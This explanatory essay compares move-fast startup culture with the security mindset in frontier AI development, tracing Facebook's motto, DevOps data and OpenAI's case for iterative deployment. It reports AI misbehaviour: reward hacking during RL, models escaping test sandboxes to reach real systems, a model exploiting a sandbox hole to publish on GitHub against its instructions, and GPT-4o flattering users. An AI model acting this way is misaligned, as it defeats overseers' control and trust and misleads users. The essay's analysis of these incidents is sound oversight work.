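# Move-fast startup norms and the security mindset in AI development

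## How frontier AI is built and what the two cultures ask of its builders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Many of their engineers learned their trade in consumer software, where the usual practice is to release early, accept some bugs and fix them after launch. These move-fast norms are named after Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". Critics of the AI companies, including many former employees, want frontier model developers to adopt the security mindset instead, which means asking how a system could fail and distrusting it until someone has given a positive argument that it will not.

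The dispute between the two cultures was public by May 2024, when Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, traced some of OpenAI's troubles to a possible clash between its new product, sales and marketing staff and earlier hires from AI research and safety. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI describes its practices rather differently, as shown below.

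Much of the dispute is about when in development a mistake can happen and whom it can affect. In ordinary software, mistakes matter at launch, but with a frontier model a good deal can go wrong earlier.

### Pretraining

Work on a new model starts with pretraining. Engineers feed a neural network an enormous body of text, have it predict each next fragment, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when a model gets its basic capabilities.

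Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to mid-2025, describes the work in *Reflections on OpenAI*. Most ideas begin as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run. The biggest runs resemble "giant distributed systems engineering", and the team has to debug unexpected edge cases as they turn up.

The typical mistake here is a silent failure, a fault that produces no error message and shows only as slightly worse or different behaviour. For example, a fault in the data pipeline might feed the network thousands of copies of the same documents without causing a crash. Engineers watch a curve of the prediction error, and a large fault will bend it, but a small one just makes the model somewhat worse than it should have been, and nobody has the better model to compare it with. At this stage, the mistake mostly hurts the company, which has wasted computing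 time.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who steals a copy has the model, even if the company never meant to sell it. According to UA.News, Anthropic has therefore moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

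### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of working through a task. Reinforcement learning (RL) teaches it one. The company gives the model many tasks, each in a training environment with its own tools and a grader, which is a program or another language model that scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage produces agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a shell, a browser or other software.

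A grader measures what its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. If it checks a program only against a few known test cases, a model can get full marks by printing the expected answers. Exploiting the grader or the test instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during reinforcement learning on a model named Mythos Preview. Staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the habit formed, and changed the training environments.

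A subtler mistake is to train on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing, and they try to keep graders from scoring it because that could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced the error to misconfigured software. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the same kind of error at OpenAI, where graders in some RL training had access to reasoning that company policy keeps from them. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

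People reading transcripts sometimes notice such problems, but automated monitors catch them more often, and their warnings help only if someone believes them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month, and in that time flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms and let the environments through.

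Anthropic reports that defective environments are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, so a bad grader used in training can cause problems for users months later. Harm can also occur during training itself, because agents run code and a gap in the sandbox gives them access to the outside world. This happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network configuration, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

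### Evaluation in sandboxes

Companies test what a model can do and how it behaves before releasing it, and increasingly during training. Testers work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching anything real. To find out the worst a model could do, they often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse requests such as writing attack code. Testers therefore have the least restrained version of the model before launch, and they may run it through the same exercise thousands of times.

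If a sandbox fails to contain a model, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment had an open internet connection. The models had been told there was none. Anthropic had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over, and it began the investigation after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own.

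A test can also mislead even if it hasn't leaked. No developer can put a model in every situation it will meet, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats test results as proxies for behaviour in real use. Capable models can recognise a test and may then act differently, though not always better. OpenAI found that models that reasoned heavily about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was a fair way to rank models but a poor way to predict how often any one of them would misbehave.

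### Internal deployment

Next, or at the same time, the company's own staff start to use the model for real work. Internal deployment means any use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Employees may give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what its staff learned from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for submissions on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a hole in the sandbox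 and then publishing its training method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and a string of later records cite it. The leak hurt nobody because it revealed only a training technique, but closing the submission would also have been too late if it had contained a stolen password or working attack code.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this persistence. Staff caught it because few people had access and someone was monitoring the sessions. They paused the model, wrote new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

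Company rules have taken time to cover this stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that crosses the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, but it requires safeguards during development only at the next threshold, "Critical". The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. By August 2026, OpenAI had accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Anthropic has likewise said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use.

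Researchers use each new model to help build its successor, which can carry a mistake from one model into the next. Lotz reports that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on more capable successors.

### Release and the live service

In a staged release, a company gives the system to a small group first and widens access step by step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out one safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and another before it may go to the public. It names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time.

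Some launches are much more abrupt. French-Owen's team built and launched Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, within seven weeks of writing its first line of code. Five of them stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the main server software, then came back for an eight o'clock announcement and switched the product on.

The typical mistake at release is that a few hundred testers fail to break a safeguard that a few million users then break in an afternoon. This can harm both users and outsiders. French-Owen saw OpenAI's safety staff concentrate on practical risks, which give a fair picture of the possible harms: hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, help with biological weapons, self-harm, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

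The company keeps changing the product after launch. A careful team first sends an update to a small share of live traffic (a canary release) and keeps the previous version ready in case it needs to switch back (a rollback). These tools work best on faults that show up in measurements. An update that makes a chatbot slightly more flattering may raise its ratings, and the users it misleads are the least likely to complain.

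### The two cultures side by side

Stated as principles, the two ways of working give different answers to the same practical questions.

| | Move-fast norms | Security mindset |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A useful product in many hands, soon, that improves with use | A system that stays within acceptable harm even when something pushes against its limits |
| Who must prove what before a release | Anyone who wants to delay must point to a concrete problem | Anyone who wants to release must show that the system is safe enough for the stated use |
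| What a failure means | A bug, and useful news about what to fix | Evidence that the reasoning behind the safeguards was wrong, perhaps in other places too |
| What happens after one | Repair or roll back, and keep shipping | Stop, find out why the safeguards missed it, and resume when the argument holds again |

The row on proof matters most because an unanswered question stops a release under the security mindset but not under move-fast norms. The formal version of the stricter demand is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training as well as release, arguing that developers should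 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

No actual company fits either column. French-Owen found that OpenAI, like early Meta, wanted to move quickly, and that small groups usually started projects without asking permission. He also found test suites that took half an hour to run, engineers who worked to make shared code hard to misuse, and many people working on safety systems. In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments.

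Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded out of concern over safety, also ships products. In spring 2026 it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new features, and set strict criteria for when each team could go back. Most teams had met them by early summer. Yet Anthropic's RL environments had also grown faster than its ability to check them. Many developers have put parts of the right-hand column in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists their commitments to test during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards do.

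### Where the positions part

Both sides test and ship, so they disagree about whether mistakes can be undone. Anthropic could throw away three days of training, but OpenAI could not take back what the other contestants had read on GitHub. Fast repair is a sensible policy if most serious errors can be reversed like Anthropic's, but not if some are irreversible like OpenAI's and much larger.

It also matters whether anyone notices a mistake in time. Move-fast norms developed around faults that are obvious when they occur, and several of the faults above were not, such as the leaked chains of thought and the open internet connection.

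The sides also differ over how much developers can learn from trial and error. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so limited, monitored use is necessary to make a model safe. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that small failures are a guide to a large one, particularly if a more capable model fails in a new way.

The last question is whether speed displaces care. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, thought so when he resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Engineers have limited time, and Anthropic's reshuffle moved people from features to security. But a fast team with good tests and a working rollback may well be safer than a slow team with neither. Only the records of particular launches can settle how often teams save time by checking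 less.

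## Where "move fast and break things" came from and why it worked for software

The startup habits now in dispute began as a reaction against software projects that fixed every requirement in advance. In February 2001, 17 software practitioners met at the Snowbird ski resort in Utah and agreed on an alternative. According to IEEE's *Agile software development*, this meant delivering working software in short cycles, typically one to four weeks, and changing direction after each one. The group expected requirements to change during a project, however well it was planned.

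Beck, Beedle and colleagues (2001) stated four preferences in *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, including "working software over comprehensive documentation" and "responding to change over following a plan". They added that the less favoured items had value too. Their principles, listed in the *Agile Manifesto*, include delivering a new working version every couple of weeks to every couple of months, and sooner if possible. The principles also include technical excellence and a pace that everyone can keep up indefinitely (reprinted in Scaled Agile Framework's *Agile Manifesto*, 2019), and neither list includes breaking things.

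### Ten deployments a day

Eight years later, in June 2009, John Allspaw and Paul Hammond gave a talk about Flickr, Yahoo's photo-sharing site, which then held 3 billion photos. According to the abstract in Data Center Knowledge (2009), the team made ten full deployments on a normal day, each putting a new version of the site on its servers.

Allspaw and Hammond's *10 deploys per day* (2009) starts from a familiar conflict between the developers who write code and the operations staff who keep it running. Operations staff refuse changes because the site keeps breaking unexpectedly. It breaks unexpectedly because nobody tells them what is coming, and nobody tells them because they always refuse. Allspaw and Hammond proposed making each change less risky instead of allowing fewer changes, which was the usual response. dev2ops' *10+ Deploys Per Day* (2009) paraphrases their proposal as better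 tools, a better working culture, and smaller, more frequent changes.

The tools were fairly mundane. Code Maven's *10+ Deploys Per Day* lists automated setup so that test machines match the live ones, a code repository shared by both departments, one-step builds and one-step deployment, and a log of who deployed what and when. Flickr's engineers tried to limit breakage. In *Dev and Ops Cooperation at Velocity 2009*, Hammond (2009) gave the aim as making many changes "without breaking it too often".

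### Facebook's motto and the Lean Startup

Facebook came to treat breakage more as a sign of health. The earliest dated use that Popik collects in *Move fast and break things* is a tweet of 4 June 2009. It says the motto "used to be" Facebook's, so the phrase is older than the tweet. On 1 October 2009, Business Insider published an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, the company's 25-year-old founder, said, "Unless you are breaking stuff, you are not moving fast enough."

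The canonical text dates from 1 February 2012, when Facebook filed its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the document a US company submits before it first sells shares to the public. In the accompanying letter, Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, told investors that the company existed for a social mission and called its method the Hacker Way, which he defined, in the passage VentureBeat quoted, as "continuous improvement and iteration". Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* reproduces the letter's milder form of the motto: "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough."

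Zuckerberg wrote that growing companies slow down because they fear mistakes more than losing opportunities by moving slowly. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on how bad the mistakes would be. Snopes also describes a clip of a younger Zuckerberg telling a lecture hall that it is more useful to make things happen and "apologize later" than to dot every i.

Staff seem to have taken the motto literally. Jocelyn Goldfein, a director of engineering at Facebook, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Lessons Learned from Breaking Things* (2013) that she caused a major problem in her fifth week and learned that the company sincerely believed every employee had a right to take risks. *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, a later essay by an insider, offers a different interpretation. The writer compares Facebook to a hiker who has climbed one hill and must go down before climbing the higher mountains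 beyond it. For example, Facebook risked its own success when it opened a network for college students to everyone, because those students could have left. The writer thinks the company was right to retire the slogan because people so often misunderstood it.

Eric Ries turned the same habits into a method in his book *The Lean Startup* (2011). Because a startup does not yet know what its customers want, Ries advises building the smallest product that can test a guess, measuring what people do with it, and then carrying on or changing course. He also favoured continuous deployment, in which every change that passes the automated tests goes live at once. In Startup Lessons Learned's *The Hacker Way* (2012), written on the day of Facebook's filing, he called the Hacker Way a manifesto for a new way of doing business and hoped that at least some of the attention on the company's results would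 go to the culture and process behind them. The venture investor Reid Hoffman similarly told founders on his podcast Masters of Scale (2018) that speed will make or break a company and imperfections will not.

### Why it paid

A company that sold software on disks had good reason to perfect it before release, because each mistake ended up on thousands of machines the company could not reach. A website runs on the company's own servers, so one fix repairs it for everyone. Users encounter a bug gradually, as they visit the affected page, and the company can limit the number further with a canary release, which gives a change to a small group of users first. Most bugs do little harm before they are fixed, and developers learn things from users' behaviour that no specification could have contained.

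Small, frequent deployments make faults easier to find and fix. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases them all together, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the engineers have 200 changes to search for it. If they deploy one change at a time, ten a day for twenty working days, 99% of deployments go well. When one doesn't, the cause is almost certainly the change they just made, which they can remove in minutes.

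In both cases the team should expect two faults a month. Deploying more often has not prevented any. It has made each one easier to find and shortened the time it stays live. The cost of a fault is roughly

(harm per hour × hours until repair) + cost of the repair + harm that remains after the repair.

Small deployments reduce the first two terms but not the third, which is close to zero for a photo site with good backups.

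Small releases are also experiments that take little effort, and Ries cared most about this benefit. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in an interview that Fortune (2016) reported. He said that a company that does things well shouldn't have to make "big crazy" moves, and that the key is to build a company focused on learning.

### The DORA surveys

The best-known evidence that frequent deployment is also safer comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that joined Google in 2018. DevOps means getting developers and operations staff to work together, much as Allspaw and Hammond urged. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim recalls that many companies once dared to deploy only once a year. His 2013 research with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble suggested that companies could deploy several times a day, and that reliability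 seemed to require smaller and far more frequent deployments.

DORA's 2025 edition measures software delivery by throughput and instability. Throughput combines how often a team deploys, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how long the team needs to recover from a failed deployment. Instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned repairs. The researchers surveyed 4,867 people in June and July 2025 and interviewed 78 developers and managers. They recruited most survey respondents through blog posts, email and social media, and added a panel to reach under-represented groups.

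Practice varies widely. About 16% of respondents deploy on demand, several times a day, while 24% deploy less than once a month. About 38% said more than 16% of their changes degrade the service. Just over half recover from such a failure within a day, but about 15% need more than a week.

DORA then sorted the respondents into seven clusters by their answers on delivery, product quality, burnout and other matters. The two best clusters, each with 20% of the sample, combine high throughput with low instability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". Another cluster, with 10% of the sample, does badly on both.

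These results show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that speed makes it stable. Another cluster, with 15% of respondents, delivers slowly and is highly stable, with little burnout. DORA also cites a cluster it labels "high impact, low cadence" as a warning about speed without stability, although it describes that cluster as both slow and unstable. Nor can we learn from comparing teams what would happen if a good team went faster. Kim lists what frequent deployment needs: automated tests, monitoring of the live service, and an architecture that lets groups work independently. A team with all of these will probably be faster and more reliable than one without them, but it may still make more mistakes when it hurries.

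The data are also self-reported. The same person estimates the team's speed and its failure rate, so someone who is happy at work may report both too favorably. DORA adjusts its estimates of AI's effects for factors such as experience and resources, but still describes them as comparisons from observational data.

For the dispute about AI, the surveys' definition of failure matters more than any of this. The surveys count a deployment as failed if it visibly degrades the service and somebody has to step in. The figures therefore leave out silent failures, and they count a minute's outage the same as a leak of private messages. They are decent evidence of how often ordinary software breaks and how fast people repair it, but they provide very little evidence of how bad the worst failure could be.

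### What AI coding tools did to stability

DORA's recent reports offer a rough test of what happens when a team speeds up without checking its work more. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in the adoption of AI tools was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. In 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. RedMonk, an analyst firm, notes that DORA changed its measures and its clustering method between the two reports, so the change in throughput may be partly due to those changes.

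Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to more changes passing through weak controls, such as limited automated testing. That is plausible, though the survey could not test it directly. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, was unsurprised. He told TechTarget that with constant pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second".

In one of its 2025 analyses, DORA found no evidence that instability does less damage among people who use AI heavily. Instability was associated with worse product performance and more burnout, whatever the level of AI use. This counts against some developers' argument that AI makes instability tolerable because teams can now fix bugs so quickly that users hardly notice. In mid-2025, though, 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode, where it works largely unsupervised, so the finding may not hold for the agents that many teams use now.

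According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI investment describes a temporary dip in productivity at many organisations, partly because developers must review far more code and partly because testing and approval become bottlenecks. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) puts the dip in the first one to three months.

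Server logs don't rely on self-reports. CircleCI (2026), which sells software for automated testing and deployment, analysed more than 28 million runs of its customers' pipelines. Average daily runs grew 59% in a year, but the median team's grew only 4%, while the top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs. CircleCI attributes the top teams' growth to their ability to validate AI-written code, an explanation that favours its own products. Pipeline runs don't measure how much code reached users or how often it broke.

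### The conditions for fixing after launch

The economics above hold only under certain conditions, and there are four:

- Each fault does little harm. A photo page that fails to load is an annoyance. A payment sent to the wrong person is more than that, and an engineer at the payments company Venmo wrote in PayPal's *Thoughts from F8* that the right phrase had always been "Move Fast, But Don't Break Things".
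- Somebody notices quickly. The arithmetic of small deployments assumes an alarm soon after the faulty change. If the fault surfaces three months later, the team has hundreds of changes to search after all.
- Repair is cheap and complete. A rollback usually works for a web page. It can cause new trouble if the update also changed a database, as Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* points out.
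- The harm falls on people who accepted the risk. Users of a free website chose it, loosely speaking, and can leave. Someone who never signed up can't.

The webcomic xkcd, which Popik also quotes, made the point by listing jobs that someone with this motto has lost, including surgeon, crane operator and air traffic controller.

### Where it failed at Facebook

All four conditions came under strain within consumer software, on Facebook's own platform. Outside developers built apps that relied on Facebook's functions, such as logging in with a Facebook account. The apps used these functions through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that one program offers to others. When Facebook changed its APIs, apps that depended on the old behaviour could stop working, and developers often complained, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is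 Over*.

Such a change was an ordinary update for Facebook, but it could be serious for a small company whose customers could no longer log in to its app. The app's users were likely to notice first, and they would blame the app. Facebook could correct its own code in one step, but it couldn't rewrite the code of every company that depended on it. Those companies had accepted Facebook's terms, but their customers had no say in when Facebook changed its software.

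On 30 April 2014, at its F8 conference, Facebook changed its motto to "Move fast with stable infra", according to AP, or "stable infrastructure", according to Business Insider. By then the platform was handling almost half a trillion requests a day (The Singju Post). Facebook guaranteed its core APIs for two years, let developers choose which version to build on, and promised to fix major bugs within 48 hours (The Next Web, 2014). Developers could now decide when to adopt a change, which addressed the problem of consent better than faster repairs would have.

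Zuckerberg said Facebook dropped the motto because it had not produced the speed that was supposed to make up for the breakage. Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, quotes him saying that breaking things "wasn't helping us to move faster", because his engineers had to slow down to fix the bugs. Hoffmann remained critical, accusing Facebook in the subtitle of "enduring contempt for the world".

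Facebook's *f8 2014* (2014) also acknowledges that people worried about sharing their information with apps, and promises them more control over it. That could help with information they had not yet shared, but even with better infrastructure, Facebook could not retrieve what apps had already copied.

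## The case that releasing early and often makes AI safer

Facebook defended its move-fast habits as good for its products. OpenAI claims that releasing early also makes AI safer. It calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what goes wrong with each to make the next one safer.

OpenAI made an early statement of this position in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which it had only "one shot to get it right". It distrusted planning from theory because most expert predictions had been wrong so far. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the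 balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two pictures of AI progress. If progress is discontinuous, AI jumps from solving toy problems to transforming everything, and developers can only rehearse by treating weak systems with extra caution. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which AGI is one point in a long series of systems and each is good practice for the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI allowed for exceptions, such as limiting a risky model to trusted users or releasing tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

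Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a newer version of the case in September 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought it very important that advanced capabilities were not "locked up forever in a small number of labs", and said that defenders against cyberattacks had lost time because access was restricted. He also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development, so he was not defending speed regardless of the risks.

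These statements combine several arguments, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

### Real use reveals what tests miss

One argument for early release is that wide use reveals rare problems that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing the problem, but it should appear about 100 times in ten million real conversations. Users also do things that testers never thought of. In 2022, after two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI concluded that it had learned far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have taught it. Misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

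Like fixing ordinary software after launch, this works only if each failure does little harm and somebody notices it. The lessons must also apply to the next model, and OpenAI itself describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for future ones. Meanwhile, the 100 failures in the example happen to real people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, made this objection to the 2025 statement, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them.

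It is also unclear how many users a company needs to learn from deployment. OpenAI caught the model that posted to GitHub against its instructions while only a few employees had access. OpenAI reports that once the model did better on tests based on such incidents, it also behaved more safely in production. The company counts this as support for iterative deployment, but it supports a cautious version with few users and close monitoring.

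Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agrees with releasing models iteratively for now, given proper precautions, but thinks the method works only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

How much a company learns from real use also depends on what it measures. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, had just become sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people by flattering them and agreeing with them.

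OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to the update's training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users tend to approve of agreement, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

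OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version so that the company could compare their reactions with everyone else's. They liked it.
- Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it.
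- Expert testers tried the model by hand, and some thought it felt slightly off.

Accounts of the testers' warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, called HH internally, too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning.

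OpenAI launched anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Four employees said that people who used HH were also more likely to come back daily, which had become an important measure for the product team.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has some sympathy for the decision. He estimates OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says relying on people's impressions feels risky because they can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. That's fair, since a company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. But OpenAI considered this update subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so it would have lost little by spending another week finding out what the testers had noticed.

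The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the rollout began.

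OpenAI then said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and tell users about subtle updates as well as large ones. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

Supporters of early release can point out that the public took three days to find a problem that had not shown up in any of those signals, and that OpenAI quickly withdrew the update and improved its process. OpenAI drew much the same lesson.

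Critics can reply that OpenAI did not need the public to find this fault. Its own testers had noticed something, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see a model deployed with goals so clearly different from those the company wanted. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

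The A/B test is awkward for both sides because it was a small release to real users, the kind of step that careful developers recommend, and its result was misleading. The users in the test enjoyed the flattery, and their clicks reflected that. OpenAI learned of the problem from people who were annoyed enough to complain in public. A slower rollout with the same measurements might only have produced more favorable results.

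The milder version of the fault lasted much longer. OpenAI had gone back to a March update known as GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, as the default model.

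The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and they do not establish how much ChatGPT contributed to each crisis. Still, OpenAI took less than a week to withdraw HH, which annoyed people, and months to replace the version that many of them liked.

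### Small steps and sudden jumps

OpenAI's second argument is that frequent releases help society adapt. In 2023 it wrote that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes were still relatively low. This works if each release is a small step and does not make the next one arrive much sooner.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted the first condition. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from their predecessors. Mowshowitz thinks several already did, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. He expects later jumps to matter more, because an increase in capability could both make a safety method fail and make that failure more dangerous.

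ChatGPT shows how hard it is to judge the size of a step. Brockman recalled in the Stratechery interview that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5, partly to try out the infrastructure before GPT-4 arrived. About 200 people had tested it, and the company had to pay them to use it. Staff called the launch a "low-key research preview", but demand broke every system they had, including the login page. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, after what Brockman said was a six-month delay.

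ChatGPT ran on a model that OpenAI considered outdated, but to everyone else it was probably the biggest jump so far. A company can choose how much better its next model is, but not how big the change will feel to the public. Mowshowitz calls the release a "starting gun" for AI spending and interest. If he is right, releasing ChatGPT shortened the time OpenAI wanted to give society to adapt.

A related argument is that withheld capability builds up and then arrives all at once. Roughly, the size of the jump that the public experiences is

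pace of development × time since the last release.

A company that releases every two months instead of once a year delivers a sixth as much progress each time. This is a reason to prefer frequent releases only if the pace of development is fixed, because a company can also make each jump smaller by developing more slowly. OpenAI did not treat the pace as fixed in 2023, when it wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that developers may need to slow down together at critical junctures.

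Brockman's concern about power applies even if the eventual jump is harmless. While a company withholds a model, its staff can use it, and everyone else falls further behind them. Slower development would reduce this gap too, but no single company can make its rivals slow down.

### Defenders need access

Brockman's main argument in 2026 was about cybersecurity. Once a leading company's model can find and exploit software flaws, attackers will eventually get similar abilities. He calls the time in between the "Defender's Window" and wants companies to use it to find and repair their own flaws. When developers severely restricted access to such models, the field kept advancing and defenders lost part of that time.

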